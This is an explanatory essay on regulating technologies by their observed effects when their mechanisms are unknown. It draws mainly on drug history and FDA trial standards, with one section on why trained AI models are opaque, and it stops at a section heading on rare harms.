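# Releasing technologies whose mechanisms are not understood: regulation by observed effects

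## What does it mean to release something without knowing how it works?

Some technologies work before anyone can explain them. A drug may relieve pain, or a computer program may spot disease in a photograph, without its makers knowing how. A government agency decides whether the public may use a new drug, a hospital decides on a new procedure, and often the company alone decides on software. Each can release the technology based on its observed effects or hold it back until somebody understands it.

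Doctors have often adopted treatments before anyone knew how they worked. On 16 October 1846, at Massachusetts General Hospital, the dentist William Morton had a patient breathe ether while a surgeon cut a tumour out of his neck, and the patient said afterwards that he had felt no pain. Doctors went on to use general anaesthesia millions of times. Yet when Emery Brown trained as an anaesthesiologist at the same hospital some 140 years later, nobody in the field seemed able to tell him how it worked, as he recalls in Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia*. Developers of artificial intelligence are now in a somewhat similar position, because they can check a model's answers but can't follow its reasons for them. Whether medicine is a good precedent for them depends partly on what "not knowing how it works" means, since the phrase can mean several things.

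### Levels of understanding

Pharmacologists call the missing explanation the mechanism of action, meaning the chain of causes by which a drug (or, by extension, any technology) produces its effect. *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy* (Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues, 2024) strictly distinguishes it from efficacy, a product's ability to have the desired effect in patients. Researchers can establish efficacy by giving people the drug under test conditions and observing the results, but to establish the mechanism they have to find out how the drug produces those results.

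Many steps lie between taking a drug and feeling its effect. A drug usually starts by binding to a target, most often a protein. Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender (2021), in *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)*, call the target a relatively "shallow" level of explanation, because binding is only the first event. The target then alters the behaviour of other proteins, which pass signals along pathways inside the cell. These signals change which genes the cell reads, its metabolism and sometimes its shape. The whole process differs from one tissue to the next. The result the patient cares about, such as relief from a headache, occurs beyond the level of the cell.

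The deeper levels of understanding have practical uses. The breast-cancer drug trastuzumab binds to a protein called HER2, which some tumours carry in very large amounts. Researchers also know which growth pathway HER2 feeds. When a tumour mutates so that the drug can no longer bind, they can look for another point at which to interrupt that pathway, which they couldn't do if they knew only the drug's target.

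Aspirin passed through these levels slowly. In 1763 the Reverend Edward Stone reported that a willow extract had helped 50 patients with fever, so he had only an observed effect. Buchner purified the likely active ingredient, salicin, in 1828, and in 1897 Felix Hoffmann made pure acetylsalicylic acid, which Bayer soon sold as aspirin. The company's chemists now knew which molecule they had and how to make it, but not what it did inside the body. According to the historical account in *Aspirin*, that was unknown until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that the drug suppresses the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

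Researchers worked out the molecular detail of aspirin's action in the mid-1970s, although people often date the discovery of its target to 1971. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts that Majerus and collaborators did this using radioactively labelled aspirin and proteins from human platelets. Aspirin disables cyclooxygenase, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, by attaching a small piece of itself, an acetyl group, to it. Researchers found a second form of the enzyme in 1991 and reported a third in 2002. In the 2000s they also traced effects of aspirin on energy production in cells, on nitric oxide and on a protein complex that switches on inflammatory genes. Simon and colleagues count at least five affected pathways and conclude that the mechanism "is still unclear".

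That verdict is strict, because blocked prostaglandin production remains the standard explanation of why aspirin eases pain, and the open question is how much the other pathways add. A drug's mechanism can also be fairly well understood for one use and speculative for another. Doctors give aspirin to some pregnant women to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy marked by high blood pressure, but *Controversies and Clarifications Regarding the Role of Aspirin in Preeclampsia Prevention* offers only postulated mechanisms for this effect, among them a direct effect on how the placenta forms.

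### Anaesthesia and lithium now

More than 300 million patients a year receive general anaesthetics, according to *Windows to Consciousness*. Researchers know the main molecular targets of several of these drugs. Propofol binds to one type of receptor in the brain, ketamine blocks a different one, and dexmedetomidine reduces the release of norepinephrine. Yet an MIT study described in *Propofol, ketamine, and dexmedetomidine knock you out differently* (2026) found that all three upset the same balance between stability and excitability in the brain. In October 2026, a team led by Andrea Luppi at Oxford reported that in six species, from humans to roundworms, activity in different parts of the nervous system becomes less coordinated under anaesthesia and less predictable from its own past.

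Asked in June 2026 about anaesthesia, Brown said that "we now understand the principal mechanisms". Cockerill (2026) reports Luppi's results in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover*, but writes that a full understanding is still missing. The two are probably referring to different levels of explanation. Researchers have identified candidate molecular targets and a pattern of brain activity, but the links between them are less well established. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, says it is unclear which of the molecular targets matter most.

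Even the first link is in dispute for lithium, a simple salt that psychiatrists use to steady mood in bipolar disorder. John Cade tried it in 1949 on about a dozen patients with mania because of a theory about uric acid. The theory was wrong, but the drug worked. Belmaker (2025), in *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?*, reviews the explanations proposed since. For two decades the most popular was that lithium deprives overactive nerve cells of a substance called inositol, but when Belmaker's laboratory tested another compound that lowers inositol in the brain, it did not reproduce lithium's effects in key animal tests. Another theory is that lithium works by blocking an enzyme, GSK-3, but it does this only at or above the top of the dose range that patients take. Belmaker concludes that the mechanism is still unknown after seven decades of work.

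Belmaker thinks psychiatry overrates lithium in general, but others are less pessimistic. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* treats blocking GSK-3 as one of the drug's key mechanisms. Sakrajda and Rybakowski (2025) review many candidate mechanisms more sympathetically in *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action*, but they also say that nobody has fully worked out how lithium helps.

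### How common is this?

Gregori-Puigjané, Setola and colleagues (2012), in *Identifying mechanism-of-action targets for drugs and probes*, cite earlier reviews which found that nobody knew the main target of 7% of approved drugs, and that for as many as 18% the mechanism was not clearly established. They tried to shrink the first group. They started with 1,382 approved drugs in the DrugBank database, of which 127 had no listed target, and set aside 49, mostly skin drugs, diagnostic agents and drugs that do not act on a protein. A program compared the chemical structures of the remaining 78 with those of molecules that bind to some 2,500 known targets, because similar molecules tend to bind to the same targets. The researchers then searched the literature for confirmation. With the help of a newer edition of the database, they reduced the number of drugs without a known target to 13, less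 than 1% of the drugs in it. In a separate collection of drugs approved around the world, the number fell from 352 to just over 40.

Most of the missing targets had already been reported in published papers but were absent from the databases. The team also found the opposite error. Pharmacologists had long accepted two kinds of receptor as the targets of benzquinamide, an anti-nausea drug, but it did almost nothing when the team tested it on them. Metformin, one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the world, remained on the list of unexplained drugs, and nine years later Trapotsi and colleagues still described its action as unclear.

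The count of 13 concerns only targets, so it doesn't show that medicine understands 99% of its drugs. The 18% also concerns targets, since it comes from a review in which only about 82% of drugs could be assigned a target protein. As Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues write, "demonstrating a target does not demonstrate a mechanism of action". A drug that binds a protein in a test tube may not do so in a living body at the doses people take. It may also need several targets at once, in which case finding one leaves the others hidden. And the important target can change with the indication, the specific use and group of patients for which regulators approve a drug. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* (Hunter, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of imatinib, which most likely works through one protein in a form of leukaemia and through another in certain gut tumours.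 Nobody seems to have counted the drugs whose action researchers can trace from target to patient. Aspirin would easily pass the database's test of having a known target but fail the fuller standard of Simon and colleagues.

US law does not require a known mechanism, and even some very new products lack one. Simon and colleagues reviewed the documents for the 27 therapies made of living cells that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved by February 2024. For four of them, the manufacturers state that the mechanism is unknown or not established. The FDA approved one of those four, the melanoma treatment Amtagvi, in 2024.

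### Testing an effect without explaining it

Where they can, regulators rely instead on randomised trials. Suppose a thousand people with headaches volunteer, and a computer randomly assigns each of them to aspirin or a dummy pill. The two groups should then be alike on average in age, headache severity and even traits that nobody has thought to measure. If more people recover in the aspirin group, by a margin that luck is unlikely to produce, the researchers can attribute the difference to the drug. They don't need to know how aspirin affects prostaglandins to draw this conclusion, so a trial in 1900 could have reached the same result as one today.

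A trial usually reveals little about how a treatment works. Simon and colleagues discuss CAR T-cell therapy, in which doctors fit immune cells with an artificial receptor so that they attack leukaemia. To show that the cells work as their designers suppose, researchers would want to compare them with unmodified cells, cells carrying an empty receptor, dead cells, and cells of another type that carry the right receptor. They can run all of these comparisons in a dish and most of them in animals, but only one or two are ethical in sick people. Simon and colleagues judged that only two of the trials behind the 27 approved cell therapies provided substantial evidence about mechanism.

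### Why a trained AI model is opaque

Companies also release AI systems without knowing how they work. This can seem odd, because programmers write these systems and ought to know what is in them, whereas chemists developed aspirin from a compound found in a tree.

For ordinary software that is roughly true. A modern AI model is different because its makers write the code that trains it but not the rules by which it then behaves. Take a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The programmers specify a long series of calculations that turn the photograph into a verdict. These calculations contain a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which start out more or less random. The training program runs the model on a photograph that doctors have already labelled and measures how far the verdict is from the label. It then works out which small change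 to each weight would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η × ∂L/∂*w*, where L is the error and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over thousands or millions of photographs. Nobody types in a rule that small bleeds in the retina suggest disease. If the finished model responds to small bleeds, it does so because training has adjusted the weights to values that produce that response. The same is true if it responds to something else in the photographs that happened to accompany the disease. Language models are trained by the same kind of process, using text instead of photographs.

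The result is an opaque system, or black box. People can see what goes in and what comes out, but they cannot follow the reasons. The makers of a model do have one large advantage over Hoffmann, which is that nothing in it is physically hidden. They can read every weight and stop the calculation halfway to examine it. But each weight affects a huge number of answers, and each answer depends on a huge number of weights, so a printout of the weights explains about as much as a list of the positions of all the atoms in a patient would. Training again from a different random start may also produce a model with different weights. The training code is something like Hoffmann's synthesis, a dependable recipe for making the product. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained models, has so far given partial accounts.

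### Three kinds of ignorance

Someone who says that nobody knows how a drug or a model works may mean that nobody knows why it works, when it will fail, or what else it does. These gaps often occur together, and people debating whether to release something can easily confuse them.

If we don't know a technology's mechanism, then by definition we don't know why it works. A patient whose lithium is working may never notice this gap in knowledge, but people trying to make a better drug do, because, as Belmaker says, they have no rational way to design one. Brown makes the same complaint about anaesthesia.

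Not knowing when a treatment will fail directly affects patients. No laboratory test predicts who will respond to lithium. A genetic study of 2,563 patients found only one relevant place in the genome, and Belmaker thinks it is unlikely to explain much of the difference between patients. Aspirin fails when a headache's causes don't involve prostaglandins. Knowing the mechanism can help a great deal in predicting failure. Doctors test breast tumours for HER2, the target of trastuzumab, before prescribing the drug, because they have little reason to expect a benefit without it. The retina model might similarly fail at a clinic whose camera takes pictures unlike those in the training set.

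The hardest gap in knowledge to measure is what else a technology does, because testers mostly look for effects they have already thought of. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, left the market because it damaged the liver. Rosiglitazone, a close chemical relative developed as an alternative, was instead linked to heart disease. According to Trapotsi and colleagues, the exact reasons for either harm are still not fully understood.

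Researchers can make progress on one of these gaps while the others remain. The cough medicine cloperastine acts on histamine receptors, which explained why it made people drowsy, but the reason it stopped coughs was unclear until Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues found a likely target. With lithium, doctors learned to use the drug more safely without an accepted theory of what it does in the brain. After the Second World War, cardiologists recommended lithium chloride, which tastes salty, to heart patients who had to avoid ordinary salt, and many of these patients died of lithium poisoning. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou later found, first in dogs, that lithium was safe enough if doctors measured its level in the blood and kept it within a certain range. He found the range by trial and observation, using a new instrument that made the measurement easy.

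## What does drug law demand instead of a known mechanism?

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, but it doesn't have to explain why the drug works. Federal law lists what an application must contain: full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, the drug's ingredients and composition, the manufacturing method, samples, the proposed label, and certain information on patents and the drug's use in children. The list doesn't include an account of the mechanism, and the lack of one is not among the legal grounds for refusing a drug.

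### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol and sold the mixture without testing it for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

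In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The German firm Grünenthal had sold this sedative since 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She and her colleagues found the safety evidence thin, so she returned the application as incomplete. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60-day review period started again. In February 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed numb and tingling hands and feet after taking the drug for months. She asked the company about nerve damage, and then for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, which it didn't have.

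That November the paediatrician Widukind Lenz in Hamburg linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and Grünenthal took the drug off the German market within days. By the usual estimate, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. Richardson-Merrell withdrew its US application in March 1962. By then the company had given some 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors for "investigational" use, which the law hardly regulated. The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States.

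Kelsey did not know how thalidomide harmed a fetus, and neither did anyone else for decades. She held the drug back because the company had not properly studied its effects.

Congress amended the 1938 act in October 1962. The amendments ended automatic approval, tightened the rules on experiments with patients and required companies to report harms. They also required evidence of effectiveness, although thalidomide, the drug that prompted them, was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and useless drugs for years, and the thalidomide scandal gave him the votes to pass the amendments.

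The amendments introduced the standard of "substantial evidence". This standard calls for "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. From these, such experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" that the drug will have the effect its maker claims on the label. The FDA reprints the definition in its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

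The FDA also applied the new standard to drugs it had allowed onto the market since 1938 based on safety alone. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of some 3,400 products not effective. Doctors had been prescribing these for years, presumably believing they worked.

### From the laboratory to large trials

A new drug first goes through laboratory and animal tests. Toxicologists usually give it to a rodent and one other species, look for damaged organs, find a dose that does no visible harm, and check whether the drug damages DNA. They then work out a first human dose with a margin of safety. These tests check for harm rather than mechanism, but knowing the mechanism helps toxicologists interpret the results. For example, an antibody made to fit a human protein may do nothing in a rat, so the rat could look healthy even if the drug would harm a person.

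The company next asks for permission to test the drug in people. It describes what it knows about the drug's action in animals, and it may begin 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects. US regulations divide the trials that follow into three phases:

| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose | Use of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | Find side effects as the dose rises, and how the body absorbs and clears the drug | Researchers may check that the drug reaches its supposed target |
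| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for early signs of benefit and choose a dose | An effect on the target can guide the dose |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Compare the drug with a control and collect more safety data | Researchers don't need it to interpret the main result |

Companies care a lot about mechanism in the first two phases of clinical trials, since a phase 3 trial is expensive and they want some reason to expect success. But a company with good phase 2 results is free to start phase 3 even if the drug's mechanism is unknown.

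*Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists the FDA's criteria for a good study. The stated purpose is to separate a drug's effect from other influences, such as the placebo effect, biased observation or a disease that gets better by itself. Researchers must set out their aims and methods of analysis, make sure that the participants have the disease, and compare the drug with a control. They must assign participants so that the groups are comparable, usually at random. They must also measure the response reliably, analyze the results appropriately, and limit bias, for example by not telling patients or doctors who is getting the drug. These requirements make the comparison more trustworthy, and researchers can meet them all without a theory of how the drug works.

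The control can be a placebo, another dose, no treatment or a drug already known to work. In special circumstances, the FDA also accepts comparisons with past patients. These include diseases that predictably kill most people who have them and drugs whose effect is self-evident, for which the regulation gives the example of general anaesthetics. How anaesthetics work puzzled doctors for well over a century, but the drugs can qualify for this easier kind of comparison because doctors can see that they work without a placebo group. The FDA won't consider isolated case reports, however.

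### Approval and the label

Good trials are necessary for approval but don't guarantee it. The FDA's reviewers also weigh the drug's benefits against its risks. In its draft guidance, the FDA reasons that all drugs have adverse effects, so "safe" means the benefits outweigh the risks when people use the drug as the label directs. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. Reviewers might accept severe nausea and hair loss from a cancer drug that extends life, but probably not from a headache pill.

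This is why the FDA approves a drug for a particular indication. The manufacturer can market the drug only for that use. Doctors may legally prescribe it for other uses, and often do, so a drug may be used in ways that the evidence for its approval doesn't cover.

The labelling rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires manufacturers to include a "Mechanism of action" subsection in the full prescribing information for newer drugs. It summarises what researchers have established at various levels, such as receptor, membrane, tissue, organ and whole body. If the mechanism is not known, the label "must contain a statement about the lack of information".

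The mechanisms of some widely used medicines are not fully understood. The entry for lithium reads, "The mechanism of action of lithium as a mood stabilizing agent is unknown." In the label of levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, the manufacturer writes that "the precise mechanism(s) by which levetiracetam exerts its antiepileptic effect is unknown", but names a protein in nerve endings, SV2A, to which the drug binds and which may contribute to the effect. For injected paracetamol, called acetaminophen in the US, the mechanism "is not established but is thought to primarily involve central actions", meaning actions in the brain and spinal cord.

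Even a manufacturer that knows how its drug works can't use that knowledge to claim extra benefits. The Code of Federal Regulations requires substantial evidence for every indication and forbids companies to suggest other uses elsewhere in the label. The label must also generally leave out promising laboratory results that nobody has linked to a benefit in patients.

The law requires less evidence to warn of a harm than to advertise a benefit. A company must add a warning as soon as there is "reasonable evidence of a causal association" between the drug and a significant hazard, even if nobody has definitely established the cause or knows how the drug might do the harm. A mechanism alone can prompt a warning in one case, when it is well understood and might harm a developing fetus. The label must then explain it.

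### Drugs with unidentified ingredients

Botanical drugs, which are made from plants, can be even less well understood than lithium. Chemists know exactly what a patient on lithium is swallowing, but a plant extract may contain hundreds of compounds, and the FDA can approve it even if nobody knows which of them produces the effect.

In 2006, Veregen, a genital wart ointment made from green tea leaves, became the first botanical drug approved under the agency's modern policy. Most of the active material consists of catechins, a known family of plant compounds, but the rest, according to the label, includes undefined constituents of the leaves. How the ointment clears warts is also unknown. The company showed in randomised trials that warts cleared completely more often with the ointment than with the same base without the extract.

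Trials of such a drug test only the batches that patients received, so the results may no longer apply if next year's leaves have a different chemistry. The Code of Federal Regulations requires companies to standardise a test drug's identity, strength, quality and purity, which is routine for most pills but hard for a plant. Because a botanical manufacturer can't say which ingredient matters, it has to keep all of them roughly constant. It may have to control where and how the plants grow, compare the chemical profile of each batch with earlier ones, and test several batches in patients.

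### Watching and withdrawing

Even a large phase 3 programme can miss rare harms, so the FDA keeps collecting evidence after approval. A manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also send reports. A report doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the problem, and many reported problems have other causes. The agency looks for patterns and can then require further studies, a new warning or limits on who may use the drug.

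The FDA can also withdraw approval if new evidence shows that a drug is unsafe or ineffective. Most companies pull the drug themselves first, but the maker of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, resisted. The FDA approved Makena in 2011, mainly because of one trial of 463 women who had already had a premature baby. About 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The label stated that the mechanism was not known. As a condition of approval, the company had to complete a second trial, which included about 1,700 women and found practically no difference. In that trial, 11.0% of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. The results came out in 2019, but the company contested withdrawal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The FDA based both the approval and the withdrawal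 on observed effects, but it took twelve years to remove a drug that probably didn't work.

### One trial or two?

For decades the FDA generally expected two successful trials, because the definition of substantial evidence uses the plural "investigations", which the agency read as meaning at least two. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" when it judged that to be enough. In February 2026 Prasad and Makary, two of the FDA's most senior officials, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that this combination would become the normal requirement.

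Requiring two trials makes it much less likely that a useless drug will appear to work by chance. By the usual convention, a trial of such a drug has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance that two independent trials both do so is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary accept this calculation but think it fits a world in which companies test more or less inert substances. Companies now usually know a good deal about a drug's target and can measure whether the drug changes the biological processes that lead to the outcome. Prasad and Makary also point out that a second trial doesn't help if both have the same flaw, such as an outdated treatment in the control group. They estimate that a pivotal trial, the kind on which approval is based, costs $30 million to $150 million, and it can take years.

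The strength of this argument depends on what share of the drugs that enter trials work. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, that half of them work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Then 450 working drugs and about 12 useless ones will succeed, so fewer than 3% of the successes are false. But if only 50 of the 1,000 work, 45 working drugs and about 24 useless ones will succeed, so roughly a third of the successes are false. Requiring a second successful trial reduces that share to between 1% and 2%.

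In its June 2026 draft guidance on the new policy, the FDA similarly says that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lenient for a single trial if the drug has a low chance of working to begin with, for instance because researchers don't understand the disease or the drug's mechanism well. Prasad and Makary also write that the agency may ask for more trials if a drug has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action".

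A known mechanism is not a condition of approval, but it can reduce the trial evidence that a company needs. Under the draft, a company can support its one trial with trials of similar drugs, or of the same drug in a related disease, which are relevant partly because the mechanism is similar. Evidence about the mechanism itself may sometimes serve as confirmation, for example if a single faulty gene causes the disease and the drug corrects the fault. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a separate FDA proposal for a "plausible mechanism" route for individualised therapies. The FDA could presumably still approve lithium under the draft policy, though it might demand stronger evidence from the trials.

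The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials is smaller than it sounds, because the agency had been moving in that direction for a long time. Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal to Certainty*, cite figures showing that the share of approvals backed by at least two pivotal trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new drug was one. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, that the officials' other criteria were reasonable, though he wanted more detail than a short article could give.

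Cazzola and colleagues, who are mostly lung specialists, object more strongly. They cite itepekimab, an antibody for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. It blocks a well-defined target, interleukin-33, which is a signalling protein involved in inflammation. In one of two large parallel trials, the drug cut flare-ups by 27% compared with placebo, but in the other it had no significant effect. It isn't clear which trial was misleading. If the company had run only the first, it would have had a positive result and a plausible biological explanation for it.

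Confirmatory evidence may also be a formality. Of 185 approvals between 2015 and 2023 that rested on a single pivotal trial, only 19.5% referred to supporting evidence, according to an analysis that Cazzola and colleagues cite. Lega, Provencher and colleagues add in *Redefining Regulatory Proof* that repeating a trial tests both whether the result was luck and whether it holds up elsewhere, and that studies after approval seldom make up for a missing second trial. These worries matter most for drugs with modest effects in varied groups of patients, and much less for a drug that plainly keeps people alive, since a second trial would mean withholding it from some of them.

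The policy's future is uncertain too. Legal experts told STAT that it isn't clear whether the agency can ignore the two-trial standard altogether (*FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*). Both officials had left their posts by the time the draft guidance appeared, and the draft isn't binding. Still, lawyers at Arnold & Porter think the draft could leave the FDA having to justify any request for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

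In at least one recent case, the agency accepted weaker evidence than a single trial. In March 2026 it approved leucovorin, a form of folate, for a rare condition in which too little folate reaches the brain, relying on published case reports and its own review of the literature. *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills, criticises the decision.

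### The European rule

European law also doesn't require a known mechanism. A regulator can refuse a medicine if its risks outweigh its benefits, if the company hasn't adequately shown that it works, or if its composition isn't as declared. The official product information gives the mechanism if it is known. Cazzola and colleagues describe the European Medicines Agency as the more conservative regulator, with two positive trials as its reference standard. Yet by a count they cite, a single pivotal trial supported 45% of the new active substances approved in Europe between 2012 and 2016, so practice on the two continents has differed less than the stated standards.

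Europe is more lenient with some herbal remedies. A company can register one for minor complaints without trials if people have used it for at least 30 years, normally including 15 in the EU, and that experience makes its safety and effects plausible.

### Thalidomide's return

Thalidomide returned to medical use by accident. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave some to a leprosy patient who was in too much pain to sleep. The man had erythema nodosum leprosum, a complication that causes fever and painful lumps in the skin, and within days it had improved greatly. Researchers later confirmed the effect in small double-blind trials, one against placebo and another against aspirin. By the 1990s they had evidence that the drug lowers levels of an inflammatory protein, TNF-alpha, but they still didn't know what it bound to in the body or how it caused birth defects.

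The FDA approved thalidomide for this complication in July 1998. It could do so because doctors knew when the drug was dangerous, even though they couldn't explain why. Even one tablet in early pregnancy could harm the fetus. The manufacturer, Celgene, had to run a restricted distribution programme that covered every prescription. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register. A woman who could become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception, starting four weeks before treatment. She needed a negative pregnancy test before her first dose, weekly tests for the first month and regular tests after that. Men had to use condoms. Pharmacists could hand out no more than 28 days' supply at a time, and each refill required a new prescription.

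Experience in South America suggests why the FDA insisted on these controls. Doctors there kept using thalidomide for leprosy under looser control, and in the 1990s researchers described 34 people with thalidomide injuries who had been born in the region after 1965, years after the danger became known elsewhere.

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA general powers to require such programmes, now called risk evaluation and mitigation strategies. In 2025 the agency ended the one for clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can wipe out a patient's infection-fighting white blood cells. After decades of monitoring, it had concluded that the programme was no longer necessary, although nobody had fully explained how clozapine causes this loss.

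Researchers didn't identify a protein through which thalidomide causes birth defects until 2010. Takumi Ito, Hiroshi Handa and their colleagues in Japan attached the drug to tiny beads, mixed these with extracts of human cells and found that a protein called cereblon stuck to the drug. They then gave zebrafish embryos an altered form of cereblon that thalidomide couldn't bind to, and the embryos' fins developed almost normally despite the drug.

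Cereblon helps cells label unwanted proteins for destruction. In 2018 two groups reported that thalidomide redirects it to SALL4, a protein that embryos need to form their limbs. The drug doesn't have this effect on the mouse version of SALL4, which helps explain why mice don't develop the typical limb defects and why tests on them could have been falsely reassuring. By 2010, American doctors had been prescribing thalidomide under the restrictions for twelve years, and since 2006 they had also prescribed it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The discovery gave chemists a way to check related drugs for the same danger, but the FDA continued to require pregnancy tests.

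## How much can observed effects prove on their own?

A randomised trial can establish an effect without explaining it. The reasoning behind this is mostly arithmetic, and the same arithmetic shows the limits of what the trial can prove.

### Cause without mechanism

Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright (2018), an economist and a philosopher, set out the reasoning in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. In simplified form, they write each person's outcome as

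*Y* = *βT* + *S*

Here *T* is 1 if the person receives the treatment and 0 if not. The difference that the treatment makes to that person is *β*, and *S* is the combined effect of everything else, such as age, diet and genes. Nobody can observe *β* directly, because the same person can't both take a pill and not take it. But researchers can subtract the average outcome in the untreated group from the average in the treated group:

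difference between the groups = average *β* + (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

*S*₁ and *S*₀ are the averages of everything else in the treated and untreated groups. If chance alone decides who gets the treatment, neither group has a built-in advantage, so the term in brackets would average zero over many repetitions of the trial. Researchers can therefore estimate the average *β* without knowing what makes up *S* or how the treatment works.

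In any single trial the term in brackets is rarely exactly zero, since one group may happen to contain more people who would have recovered anyway. This error tends to be smaller in larger trials, and researchers can estimate its likely size. If 300 of 500 people recover from a headache after taking aspirin, compared with 200 of 500 who took a dummy pill, the difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so luck is a poor explanation. The groups also have to stay comparable after the draw. If people guess that they got the dummy pill and take something else for the pain, they spoil the comparison, which is one reason researchers don't tell participants which pill they got.

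Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect. If aspirin raises the recovery rate in a trial by 20 percentage points, it might have cured 20% of the patients and prevented nobody from recovering, or cured 40% and prevented another 20% from recovering. Both possibilities produce the same totals, so the trial alone can't distinguish them.

### Applying the result elsewhere

The result also strictly applies only to the people who took part, at the doses and for the length of time they took the drug. They are seldom a random sample of future patients, who may be older or sicker and may take the drug for decades. Doctors learned from lithium that the dose matters too. Nobody could test every combination of drugs, because the 1,382 approved drugs that Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues started with could form about 950,000 pairs.

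A treatment usually works only alongside other conditions, which Deaton and Cartwright call support factors. A television left on can burn a house down, but only if, for example, the wiring is faulty. They give the example of programmes that pay parents to send their children to school. In 29 estimates from various countries, the effect on attendance ranged from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38, and all but four estimates were positive. It isn't surprising that the payments often work, because most parents want money and many countries have schools within reach. Where there is no school, the payments can't raise attendance, however many trials have succeeded elsewhere.

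Repeating a trial in similar conditions doesn't solve this problem. Bertrand Russell imagined a chicken that expects food whenever the farmer appears, because he has fed it every morning of its life. One day the farmer wrings its neck. Deaton and Cartwright remark that a randomised trial would have led to the same conclusion the chicken reached. To foresee its death, the chicken needed to know why the farmer was feeding it.

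Statisticians can sometimes adjust a result for a new population without knowing the mechanism. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 30 points in people under 65 and by 10 points in older people. In a trial where 80% of the patients are under 65, the average benefit is 26 points. In a town where 30% of the patients are under 65, it would be 16 points. But this adjustment works only if age is the difference that matters. If the drug helps older people less because their kidneys are weaker, the adjustment will be wrong for a town where many young people have kidney disease. To choose the right factors to adjust for, the statistician needs some idea of how the drug works or how the body handles it.

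The allergy drug terfenadine shows what such knowledge can add. Millions of Americans took it after 1985, mostly without trouble, but around 1990 doctors reported a dangerous heart rhythm in a patient who was also taking ketoconazole, an antifungal. The liver normally uses the enzyme CYP3A4 to convert nearly all of a dose of terfenadine into another substance before it can reach the heart. Ketoconazole blocks that enzyme. Once researchers understood this, they had reason to suspect every other drug that blocks the enzyme, including the common antibiotic erythromycin, without running a trial of each pair. They also had a replacement, because the substance the liver makes from terfenadine relieves allergies without the same danger to the heart. The useful knowledge here was about how the body disposes of the drug rather than how the drug relieves hay fever.

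The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), discusses a circularity in this kind of reasoning. To apply a result from rats to people, we need to know that the two are alike in the relevant respects, but if we knew that much about people, we might not need to study the rats. Steel answers that we can compare just the steps in the mechanism where the two are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, which are better at neutralising the harmful substance that the liver makes from it. Researchers can examine that step in human liver tissue without exposing anyone to aflatoxin. The approach fails if nobody knows which step to check, as when toxicologists tested thalidomide on mice in the 1960s without knowing about the protein SALL4.

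Researchers can also run another trial in the new population. This is often the better choice when the disease is common and the effect appears quickly. It's much less practical for harms that take decades to develop or affect very few people.

### Rare harms and the rule of three

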